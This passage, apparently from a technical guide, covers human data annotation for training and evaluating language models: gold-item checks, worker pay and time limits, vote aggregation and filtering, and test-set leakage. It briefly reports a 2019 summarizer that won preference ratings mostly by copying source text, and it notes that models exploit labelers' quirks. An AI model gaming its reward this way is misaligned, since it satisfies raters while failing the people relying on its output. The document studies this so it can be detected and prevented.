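Either check can also determine pay. Workers in the scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse receive a base payment, plus a bonus if they do well enough on the gold items. Nangia and colleagues used a simpler version, paying $0.50 for every three out of four gold items a worker got right. A bonus encourages care, but workers can adjust their effort to the test. In an ordinary statistical test, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the number of items n grows. Liu and colleagues find that when workers respond to the bonus, the shortfall shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n). Going from 40 to 160 gold items would then reduce it by a factor of about 2.3. The model assumes that workers know the terms and weigh effort against money, so it describes experienced freelancers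 better than workers who have misread the guideline.

### Two early OpenAI projects

OpenAI managed workers differently in its first two projects on human preferences for text. In 2019, the researchers sent their instructions to a vendor. In 2020, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and supervised the workers themselves.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
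| Source of workers | Scale AI | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge |
| Preparation | Short instructions and about 100 example comparisons | Detailed instructions and paid training with feedback |
| Contact with researchers | Through the vendor | Chat room, office hours and some video calls |
| Main check | Vendor's hidden gold items | Items shared among workers, and researchers' own labels |
| Task | Best of four | Better of two |
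| Agreement between researchers and workers | 38% to 46% | About 73% |

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports agreement rates inconsistently. The main text says that the authors agreed with the workers on 38% of story continuations and 46% of Reddit summaries. The appendix gives those figures for agreement between pairs of workers, and puts agreement between an author and a worker at 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries.

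At Scale AI, a few trusted labelers learned the task from the instructions, and the items they agreed on became gold items. Scale mixed these into a larger group of freelancers' work, showed them more or less often depending on how confident it was in each person, and removed people who did badly. But the gold answers mostly came from Scale's trusted labelers, so a freelancer who shared their misunderstanding of what the researchers wanted could still score well.

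The checks were less effective because the language model was learning from new labels as they arrived. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The gold items also came from the original model, so as the model changed and its new outputs looked different, workers could in principle tell which items were tests.

The resulting summarizer mostly copied text from its source. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences were copied from the post, yet workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some workers were mainly checking whether sentences were copied, which is quick to do. They admitted that they had failed to notice and penalise this.

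In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues gave workers large batches of summaries to compare, which left time for checks. They paid by the hour. During training, workers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and only those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement stayed. Later, 10% to 20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show workers the cases on which they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. Workers preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate; a change would have suggested that their standards were drifting.

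The agreement rates of about 40% and 73% can't be compared directly, because the first is for four-way choices and the second for two-way choices, so they don't show that closer contact raised agreement. Comparing workers with researchers within each project is fairer. In 2019 the researchers agreed with each other far more often than with the workers. In 2020 workers matched the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons and the researchers matched each other on 73%, so the workers had learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could.

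That is good evidence for the 2020 approach as a whole, but not for any single part of it, because pay, training, contact, batches and instructions all changed together. Removing weak workers may have mattered least, since the reward model did not improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of people with poorer agreement.

### A randomized trial of training

Nangia and colleagues tested some of these methods separately. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four groups, each of which wrote difficult multiple-choice questions about short passages. The first group only wrote questions, and the second also explained each one. The third and fourth took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds, with feedback and a further selection of workers after each. Experts graded the practice questions in one of these two groups, and mostly other crowd workers graded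 them in the other.

The researchers wanted questions that people could answer and models could not. On questions that people answered unanimously, they measured how far the language model RoBERTa fell behind human accuracy:

| Group | Gap between people and model | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 points | $2.00 |
| Feedback from crowd workers | 9.7 points | $5.00 |
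| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback worked best and cost less than crowd feedback, because the project had to pay the crowd graders too. Asking workers for explanations didn't help. Many reused the same text or wrote something that would fit any question, so a project that asks for explanations should read some of them early.

The advantage of expert feedback was less clear on other measures. When a stronger model, UnifiedQA, was tested on all the questions that ten people had checked, the gap was 3.0 points in the expert group and 3.3 in the group that only wrote questions. The trial also can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, because only 20% of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and they may have been better writers from the start. Finally, the trial is only indirect evidence about comparing answers, which is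 a different skill from writing hard questions.

Training is worth its cost in large projects. Each worker who reached the final round in the expert group had earned about $120 for six or seven hours of training, and an expert spent about 30 minutes grading each worker. After training, each question cost $1.75, the same as in the untrained group.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Donhauser and colleagues compared different kinds of annotators on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators chose the topics a sentence evaluated, such as food or service, and the sentiment towards each. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. Three students, three Prolific workers and five runs of the language model Gemma labelled each sentence, and each group's majority answer became its label. One expert revised labels from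 an earlier project.

The table shows agreement within each group as an F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets of labels on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows how well another language model, LLaMA, matched a separate test set after training on each group's labels.

| Labels from | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
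|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | One annotator | One annotator | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, it made little difference to the trained model whether the labels came from the crowd or an expert. On the harder one, the expert's labels were 6 points better than the crowd's. Crowd workers often marked too many words or only part of a phrase. A developer can save money by using crowd workers for simple choices and keeping experts for tasks where many kinds of mistakes are possible.

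The agreement scores are a poor guide to this. Gemma's runs agreed almost perfectly because they used the same model and instructions, yet LLaMA did no better when trained on Gemma's labels than on the students'. The students' low score on the easier task came largely from two students who marked unmentioned topics as "neutral". Checking the first 20 sentences each student labeled would probably have caught this mistake. Donhauser and colleagues later warned the crowd workers about it, so the crowd workers had slightly better instructions than the students.

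The expert also had an advantage because the test set came from two experienced annotators who followed the same updated rules. A model trained on the expert's labels may have scored better partly because it learned the same conventions.

### Pay, time limits and unclear scoring

Many workers say they can't do the job properly in the time allowed, but checks on workers assume that a careful person can. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the US and interviews with 15 of them (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Those surveyed included people who rate search results, train chatbots and moderate content, and earned a median wage of $15 an hour.

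Time limits are the most direct cause of error. More than half of the workers with a target time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours: "if you go over, you're just not getting paid for it". A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length answer. Reading two 600-word outputs at 240 words a minute takes about five minutes, which leaves no time to check facts, so the worker has to judge by what is visible at a glance, such as length and formatting.

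Some payment rules reward a particular answer. The same Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid only if it did. A worker close to the deadline has a strong reason to report a borderline output as misbehavior.

Unpaid preparation affects who does the work and how well they know the guideline. In the survey, 26% of workers were not paid for training and 53% were not paid for qualification tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that Outlier's workers described their training and meetings as mostly unpaid. People who lose money by studying a guideline will skim it. Unpaid tests also favour applicants who can afford to work for free, and they aren't necessarily the best annotators.

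Only 14% of the surveyed workers found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. One worker who had used several platforms often got no reason for a rejection and asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" A former Outlier worker with business expertise called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective" and said a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down. When workers don't know the standard, they have to guess what the reviewer likes, and their labels may match the reviewer's preferences more than the guideline. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

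The survey probably overrepresents dissatisfied data workers, because its organisers campaign for better conditions and recruited people through social media and worker networks. Respondents also valued the flexible hours and remote work. In another survey, of Mechanical Turk workers, described by UCLA Anderson Review, only one in five called the platform unfair. The first survey also recorded workers' opinions about accuracy rather than measuring it. A developer could measure the effect of a time limit by randomly giving some workers twice as long and comparing the two groups' scores on gold items.

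Workers and platforms have conflicting interests over suspensions. In the union's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, most of them without pay. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, said the platform withheld its reasons to keep scammers from learning how it caught them, and objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". The platform's concern is legitimate, because gold items stop working once people can recognise them. But a developer can keep the current gold items secret and still publish the pass mark, explain mistakes on retired items, and have a person review each suspension. With 40 gold items and a pass mark of 33, about one in 25 workers who are right 90% of the time will fail by chance.

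## How many labels does each item need, and how are they combined?

Workers who pass every check still make mistakes, so many projects collect several labels for each item and combine them. How much this helps depends on how often each worker is right and on whether workers tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority of three adds

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each worker finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two workers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as for one person answering twice. Preference projects often report agreement of about 73%, which gives p = 0.84. If three such workers vote, the majority is right when at least two of them are:

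majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 93%, and a majority of five would be right 97% of the time.

In this model, a two-to-one majority is right 84% of the time, the same as a single label, because two opposing votes cancel out. A unanimous vote of three is right 99% of the time. Developers can save money by buying a third label only when the first two differ, which gives the same majority answers with an average of 2.27 labels per item instead of 3.

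In Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, taking the most common of three workers' labels (the modal label) raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This isn't directly comparable to the 93%, which is accuracy, because the researchers also make mistakes. They agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so by the same formula each was right about 84% of the time, and even perfect labels would match a researcher only that often. Labels that are right 93% of the time would match on 0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 79%, so the researchers' own errors explain most of the gap between 93% and 77%.

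The last two points may be due to chance or to errors that workers share. If 46% of comparisons are obvious to everyone and the other 54% are so hard that workers guess, two workers again agree 73% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 73% of the time, the same as one worker. Voting lowers accuracy on misleading items. If only 30% of workers would choose the right answer, a majority of three chooses it 22% of the time.

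Three labels per item aren't enough to tell whether workers are guessing on hard items or making independent slips, because all three workers agree on 59.5% of items in both cases. Five labels are enough, because all five workers would agree on 42% of items if slips were independent and on 49% if workers guessed on the hard ones. A pilot with five labels on each of a few hundred items would show which explanation fits better.

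### More labels or more items?

The original case for repeated labelling dates from 2008, when Mechanical Turk made labels very cheap. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, bought ten labels per item on five language tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. On average, the mean of four workers' ratings agreed with other experts' ratings as well as one expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten didn't match an expert on fear.

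Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, asked when developers should spend money on labelling new items rather than relabelling old ones. They took 12 datasets with known answers, made some labels wrong at random, and trained simple classifiers on the results. On a mushroom dataset with 100 initial examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling those examples improved the classifier more than adding new ones. With 50 initial examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, adding new examples was better.

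Cost also affects the choice, because adding a new item means paying for both the item and its label. When an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Preference data usually has the opposite costs. A language model can generate two more outputs for very little, while every extra label requires another person to read both. If workers are right 84% of the time, a developer can use 30,000 labels to get 30,000 comparisons with 84% accuracy, or 10,000 comparisons with three labels each and 93% accuracy. The larger set has more mistakes but covers three times as many prompts, and training averages out independent mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison for this reason.

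A study of a related problem also supports spreading the budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel of annotators would label emotions after seeing some of their votes. In three datasets, the second extra vote on an item reduced the prediction penalty only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better at all 15 budget settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. Because the goal was to predict panels' votes, these results don't settle how best to split a budget for training a reward model.

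A project can also choose which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues tested this with labels that were right 60% of the time:

| How they chose items for more labels | Average classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.7% |
| Items with uncertain votes | 76.4% |
| Items on which trained classifiers were uncertain | 78.8% |
| Both kinds of uncertainty combined | 79.5% |

Any measure of how uncertain an item's label is has to account for the number of votes. Choosing the items with the most evenly split votes did worse in the long run than labelling every item in turn, because the program kept buying labels for a few divided items and never returned to items that the first three workers had all labelled incorrectly.

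Sheng and colleagues simulated labeling errors and assumed that all workers were equally accurate and all items equally hard. With real comparisons, people can stay divided however many of them judge an item, especially if their tastes differ. A sensible limit is three labels per training item, or five for the small share used to study disagreement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates that test items may need dozens of labels each.

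### Giving better workers more weight

Majority voting gives every worker the same weight, which is wasteful when some are much better than others. If three workers are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 86% of the time, less often than the best worker alone.

To weight workers by accuracy, a project needs to know how accurate they are. Gold items are one way to find out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found another for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the workers' accuracy and the true answers in turn:

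1. Treat the majority answer as true and calculate how often each worker matches it.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
3. Recalculate the accuracies, giving each possible answer as much weight as its probability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara judge the same 800 comparisons. All three agree on 430. Ana is outvoted on 70, Ben on 150 and Cara on 150. Ana therefore matches the majority on 730 comparisons (91.3%), and Ben and Cara each match it on 650 (81.3%).

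The first question is whether Ana is right on the 70 comparisons where she stands alone. The chance that she is right and both others are wrong is 0.913 × 0.187 × 0.187, or 0.032. The chance of the reverse is 0.087 × 0.813 × 0.813, or 0.058. The probability that Ana is right is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.058), about 36%, so at first the majority wins. Repeating the steps changes the result:

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cara's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
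|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 36% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 77.9% | 44% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 76.9% | 48% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 76.6% | 51% |
| Final | 95.0% | 75.0% | 68% |

Ben and Cara each disagree with the other two workers about twice as often as Ana does, which suggests that they make more mistakes. When they agree with each other but not with Ana, it is more likely that both are wrong than that she is, so the method chooses Ana's answer on those 70 comparisons. If its assumptions hold, accuracy rises from 92% with majority voting to 95%. The final labels in this example are all Ana's, and the other two workers' labels were used only to identify her as the most accurate.

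The full method also estimates each worker's error rates separately for each true answer. This helps when a worker rarely labels harmless outputs as harmful but often misses harmful ones.

Snow and colleagues estimated the same error rates from gold items instead. If each worker has a single accuracy, the weight of their vote is ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). Ana's vote would weigh 2.94 and the others' 1.10 each, so she would outvote them. With separate error rates, weighting improved accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 when they judged which of two events came first.

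### When the weights mislead

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the Dawid-Skene method assumes that each worker's error rates stay constant and that, among items with the same true answer, one worker's mistakes don't depend on another's. If Ben and Cara both favoured longer outputs, they would often be wrong together, and the method could treat Ana's correct answers as errors.

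The method also needs many labels from each person. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators, so three labels per comparison works out to about 19 labels per person. Even with known right answers, an accuracy of 75% estimated from 19 labels would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, which would make it hard to tell Ana and Ben apart.

Evidence is mixed on whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid-Skene method beat majority voting by six to seven points when some annotators were deliberately wrong, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. A simpler scheme that weighted annotators by how well they matched the consensus did no better than majority voting with three votes per item, because the consensus was wrong on a fifth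 of the items. The simulated annotators made independent mistakes at fixed rates, as the Dawid-Skene method assumes, but real workers may not. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. Weighting is most useful when a few workers whose accuracy varies widely each label hundreds of items.

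The method can do harm when there is no single true answer. Suppose 60% of workers like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. The method treats the smaller group as inaccurate and reduces its weight on every comparison, including those where length doesn't matter.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends treating aggregation as a vote among people with different views, not only as a way to remove noise. One option is a soft label, which records how the workers split (for example, two in three chose A) instead of only the majority answer. Soft labels can also help when there is a right answer but workers often get it wrong. Sheng and colleagues trained classifiers on weighted copies of each item, one for each answer workers had chosen. This often beat majority voting when labels were right 60% of the time, but had no advantage at 80%.

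### Keeping only the labels that agree

Some projects discard the labels that differ most from the rest. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected three ratings of each output and added two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. They kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also clarified the guideline, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and had the vendor's staff review every annotation at least twice. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the team dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The team and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

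Part of this rise may be a real improvement, since a clearer guideline and better annotators should produce better labels. But filtering alone can also raise agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 without collecting new labels. They kept the three closest votes for each comparison and dropped the comparison if those votes differed by more than 2 points. Removing comparisons whose average rounded to zero then raised kappa to 0.878.

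HelpSteer3-Preference used the same filter on three to five votes and reports a kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter, but we can't tell from the final score how much each contributed.

A high kappa is weak evidence of reliability when it is calculated after filtering out labels that disagree. Suppose a researcher labels each of 1,000 items by tossing a coin five times. At least three of the five tosses must match, so the researcher can keep three matching tosses per item and discard the rest. The remaining labels agree perfectly, and heads and tails are about equally common, so kappa is 1 even though every label came from a coin toss.

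The same counting applies to the HelpSteer preference scale, which runs from −3 to 3 with no zero. At least three of any five votes favour the same output, and those three differ by at most 2 points. The rule against larger differences therefore never removes a comparison with five votes, even if all five workers answered at random. With three random votes, only 60 of the 216 possible combinations pass the rule, but weighted kappa among those 60 is about 0.8.

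The real workers were not answering at random. Their kappa was 0.489 before filtering, and the rule removed only about 10% of their comparisons, whereas it would remove 72% if the answers were random. But the kappa of 0.89 after filtering mostly reflects which labels the researchers kept. Projects should report agreement before and after filtering, as both HelpSteer2 papers do.

### The case for filtering

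Filtering can still improve the labels. If workers make independent mistakes and each is right 84% of the time, the majority label from three workers is right 99% of the time when all three agree, but only 84% of the time when they split two to one. Dropping the items with split votes therefore removes most of the errors. A single vote of "much better" for the wrong output may also come from a worker who mixed up the two buttons, and removing it keeps that mistake from distorting the average.

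Wang and colleagues knew that disagreement could reflect taste as well as mistakes. They chose the 2-point limit for HelpSteer2 as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. A reward model trained on the filtered dataset scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's public preference data scored 73.9%. The datasets also differed in prompts, outputs, guidelines and rating methods, so the comparison supports HelpSteer2 as a whole but doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

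A better test would be whether a new person agrees with the filtered labels. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) did something close to this in an audit of HelpSteer3, reported in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They set aside one annotator's vote on a comparison and, if the other annotators all favoured the same output, checked whether that annotator did too.

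| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The filter guaranteed the 100% rates. If two votes average more than 1.5, at least one of them is 2 or 3. A vote for the other output is −1 or lower, which is at least 3 points below that, and the filter had already removed any comparison with such a gap.

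The audit's totals confirm that it used only surviving votes. It took 7,165 test votes from 2,467 comparisons, exactly the number expected if every comparison had three votes. The 2,349 unanimous comparisons would then supply three test votes each, and the 118 split ones would supply one each.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% doesn't mean universal agreement. The audit is also poor evidence on the question they wanted to answer, whether stronger preferences are more reliable, because the filter alone could produce the difference between weak and strong preferences. Researchers who have the raw votes could set one vote aside before filtering, filter the rest, and then check whether the vote they set aside matches them. If the votes were coin tosses, it would match 50% of the time, however well the remaining votes agreed with each other.

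### Does training on agreed items help?

Filtering may make labels more accurate, but it also removes difficult comparisons, which a reward model may need to learn small differences. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this trade-off on a simulated walking figure. For each pair of video clips, fifty people chose the better example of standing, walking or running. The researchers then trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the lowest agreement.

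The table shows how well the figure performed after training with each reward model. A score of 1 means it performed as well as a figure trained on the task's true scoring rule.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most agreed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 most disputed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The most disputed pairs were the worst training data on all three tasks. But random pairs beat the pairs with the most agreement on two tasks and were within a standard deviation of them on the third, so selecting for agreement brought no meaningful gain. The high-agreement pairs probably had obvious differences, and a model learns little from those about how to judge pairs that are close in quality.

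The experiment is limited evidence about language models. It covers one early round of training, when the figure mostly moved at random, and the highest and lowest groups shared 27 pairs. Each label was also the majority of 50 votes, which had already removed most individual mistakes. Filtering might help more when each pair has only one or two votes.

Studies of text have found similar results. Stiennon and colleagues asked workers how confident they were in each choice. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them still helped. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chatbots meant to be engaging, three annotators judged pairs of replies from user traffic. Reward models trained on all the votes, including conflicting ones, still did well on a test set of unanimous pairs. The paper cautions that tasks requiring factual precision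 may need stricter agreement.

A developer can test a filter by training one reward model on the filtered comparisons and another on all the comparisons, then scoring both on test items held out from both filtering and training. Training a third model on a random sample the same size as the filtered set would separate the benefit of cleaner labels from the harm of having fewer.

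## How are validation and test sets kept separate and reliable?

Developers usually divide labelled data into three sets. They train versions of a model on the training set, choose one using the validation set, and then use the test set to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new items.

Researchers need a separate test set because the model with the highest validation score is often there partly by luck. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each of their injury classifiers, with different settings and random starting points, and kept the version that missed the fewest injuries. If 25 versions of a model are each right on 80% of items and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 83.5% on 500 validation items. A test set that nobody has used to choose anything gives a fair estimate of the true 80%.

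A test set for a reward model contains stored human labels, and developers count how often the model matches them. A test set for a language model may contain only prompts, with people judging new outputs each time, as in InstructGPT's main evaluation. Either can leak into training through shared prompts or sources, shared annotators, or guidelines tuned on test items.

### Shared prompts and sources

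Dividing the data at random doesn't keep the training and test sets separate. If an annotator ranks nine outputs to one prompt, a random division puts some of the 36 resulting pairs in the training set and others in the test set, so the reward model is tested on outputs it was trained on. Customers also reuse their prompts. A shop might send the same request 300 times with a different product name each time, and a model could do well on the test by memorizing the template.

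Ouyang et al. removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most about 200 from each organisation, and put all of an organisation's prompts in the same set. They describe this as a split by user in the main text and as a split by organisation in the appendix. Splitting by organisation is safer because people in the same organisation often share templates.

A set can still depend too much on a few customers. The reward model's validation set averaged 28 prompts per customer, so its 14,399 customer prompts came from about 500 customers. The final test set averaged 1.8 prompts per customer. If results on two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, then 28 prompts from one customer give about as much information as eight prompts from different customers. A test set should therefore take one or two prompts from each customer.

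Altered copies of an item are harder to spot. Redwood's contractors rewrote story excerpts to fool the classifier, and a bug in their rewriting tool let 15 rewrites of validation excerpts into the training set. The team found the bug after training its final classifiers. Correcting it didn't change which classifier versions the team would have picked, and the test set had no such leak. Developers can prevent this by assigning every source item to a set before anyone rewrites or translates it, and storing the source item's identifier with each copy.

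Published test sets also leak into training data, because developers collect that data from the internet. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a significant portion of AlpacaEval, a public test, in a collection of real chatbot conversations, so they kept HREF's 4,258 test prompts private and published a separate set of 430 for development. They also chose a judge model (a language model that picks the better output in place of a person) that they could run on their own computers, since sending the prompts to another company would have disclosed them. Models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.98 or higher, so developers lose little by using the public set for everyday work.

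### Shared annotators

Training encourages a model to exploit any quirk in how people label its data. If the same people then evaluate the model, exploiting those quirks raises its score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls such an evaluation "perilous". A high score shows that the model has learned what its labelers reward, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers want. The paper therefore includes samples of its models' output so that readers can judge for themselves.

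Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much a model learns about annotators. They trained the language model BERT on three datasets of questions or sentences that crowd workers wrote. In one experiment, they added the writer's identity to each example. In another, they tested the model on examples from groups of five workers whose writing was not in the training data.

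| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen writers, compared with a random split | −12.4 to −23.3 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

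The model performed better on all three datasets when given the writer's identity, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. It could also identify some of the most productive writers from their text alone.

To check whether accuracy fell on unseen writers only because their questions were harder, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer's work at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of it into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse because its training data lacked examples of that writer's habits, not because the questions were inherently hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which is much larger and depends less on a few writers.

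These annotators wrote text, so their style appeared in the model's input. People who only choose between outputs leave fewer traces, so the effect is probably smaller. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the training labelers and 69.6% of choices by the held-out group, so sharing annotators raised the score by about three points in that project. The labelers had also written about a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training and validation sets, and splitting the data by customer doesn't separate those prompts.

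Geva and colleagues propose using different annotators for the training and test sets. InstructGPT was tested this way, with held-out labelers, who preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of individual labelers. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about other populations, and only the training labelers had been screened. A cleaner design is to screen all the workers first, then divide those who qualify at random.

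### Guidelines tuned on test items

Suppose a developer reads 50 test items on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, writes rules to settle them, and has the items relabeled. If the developer tends to write rules that the model already follows, the model's test score rises although the model hasn't changed. Even impartial rules will fit those 50 items better than new ones, because the developer wrote the rules for those items.

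Developers should pilot the guideline only on items that will never enter the test set, and finish the guideline before anyone labels the test set. If test annotators still find a gap, developers can write the missing rule without seeing the model's answers and apply it to every test item it affects.

Prompts for models should also be chosen on validation data, so that the test set stays untouched. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, to give InstructGPT a stronger baseline. They picked the text with the highest reward-model score on validation prompts.

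### Different priorities in training and evaluation

Even a test set with no leaks can give a misleading score if its annotators follow a different standard from the training annotators. The InstructGPT team had annotators prioritize helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because "this is what we really care about". Using the evaluation's priorities in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. The team left that for later because applications differ in how much risk they can accept, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

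Suppose the two orders of priority choose different winners on 15% of test pairs. A reward model that has learned the training order perfectly can match at most 85% of correct test labels. If annotators are right only 84% of the time, the model scores 0.85 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.16, or about 74%, instead of the 84% it would score if the two orders agreed. More training data of the same kind won't help, and a developer who sees only the 74% can't tell whether the model was trained badly or learned a different rule well.

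The mismatch makes InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 more convincing, since the model was judged by a standard that its training labels didn't put first. It also helps explain why InstructGPT, when instructed to be as biased as possible, produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A model that learned to put helpfulness first would be expected to follow that instruction.

Developers who need two standards can have annotators label the conflicting test pairs under both and report a score for each. Judge models can also deviate from the human standard. Lyu and colleagues' judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when its prompt contained the annotators' guideline and examples, and 66.3% with AlpacaEval's guideline and no examples. The examples seem to explain the higher agreement, because agreement was only 65.6% with the annotators' guideline alone.

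### A test set that got more care

Test labels need to be less noisy than training labels, so Redwood Research put more effort into labelling each test excerpt. For 89% of the training excerpts, only one contractor gave a label. For each test excerpt, two contractors gave labels, and a more trusted auditor settled any disagreement. To reduce bias, the team didn't tell contractors where an excerpt came from.

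The team wanted to measure very rare failures. Its main test set had 100,033 excerpts, of which 2,447 introduced an injury, and each finished classifier missed two or three of those. The two contractors disagreed on 0.391% of the excerpts. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every excerpt, each contractor was wrong about 0.2% of the time. At that rate, with only one label per excerpt, about 190 harmless excerpts would have been labeled injurious. The classifiers accepted about three quarters of harmless excerpts, so each would have appeared to miss more than 100 injuries. With two labels per excerpt, both contractors would be expected to make the same mistake on fewer than one excerpt.

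The disagreement rate was 10.2%, 26 times as high, on excerpts that contractors had rewritten to fool the classifiers. A rewrite counted only if the classifier rated it safe and the writer considered it injurious. As the classifiers improved, writers turned to borderline cases, such as an injury that the story only implies. Writers also had a reason to see an injury where others might not, because they couldn't submit a harmless excerpt. By the same calculation, about 5% of single labels on these excerpts would have been wrong, so independent checking was essential.

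When a training excerpt had conflicting labels, the team used a staff member's label if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. If labels tied, the team chose "yes" (injurious) over "unsure", and "unsure" over "no". It also trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as an injury. This suited a project that aimed to avoid missing injuries and in which false alarms did little harm. In a test set, the same tie rule would count the classifier as wrong for accepting excerpts that half the annotators considered harmless.

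Something similar happened by accident when a misunderstanding with the vendor left test annotators without an "unsure" option, and they labeled many borderline rewrites "yes". Even the main test set's labels were open to some doubt. Redwood's four classifiers together missed four different excerpts, only one of which the researchers described as clearly injurious.

### Agreement as a ceiling

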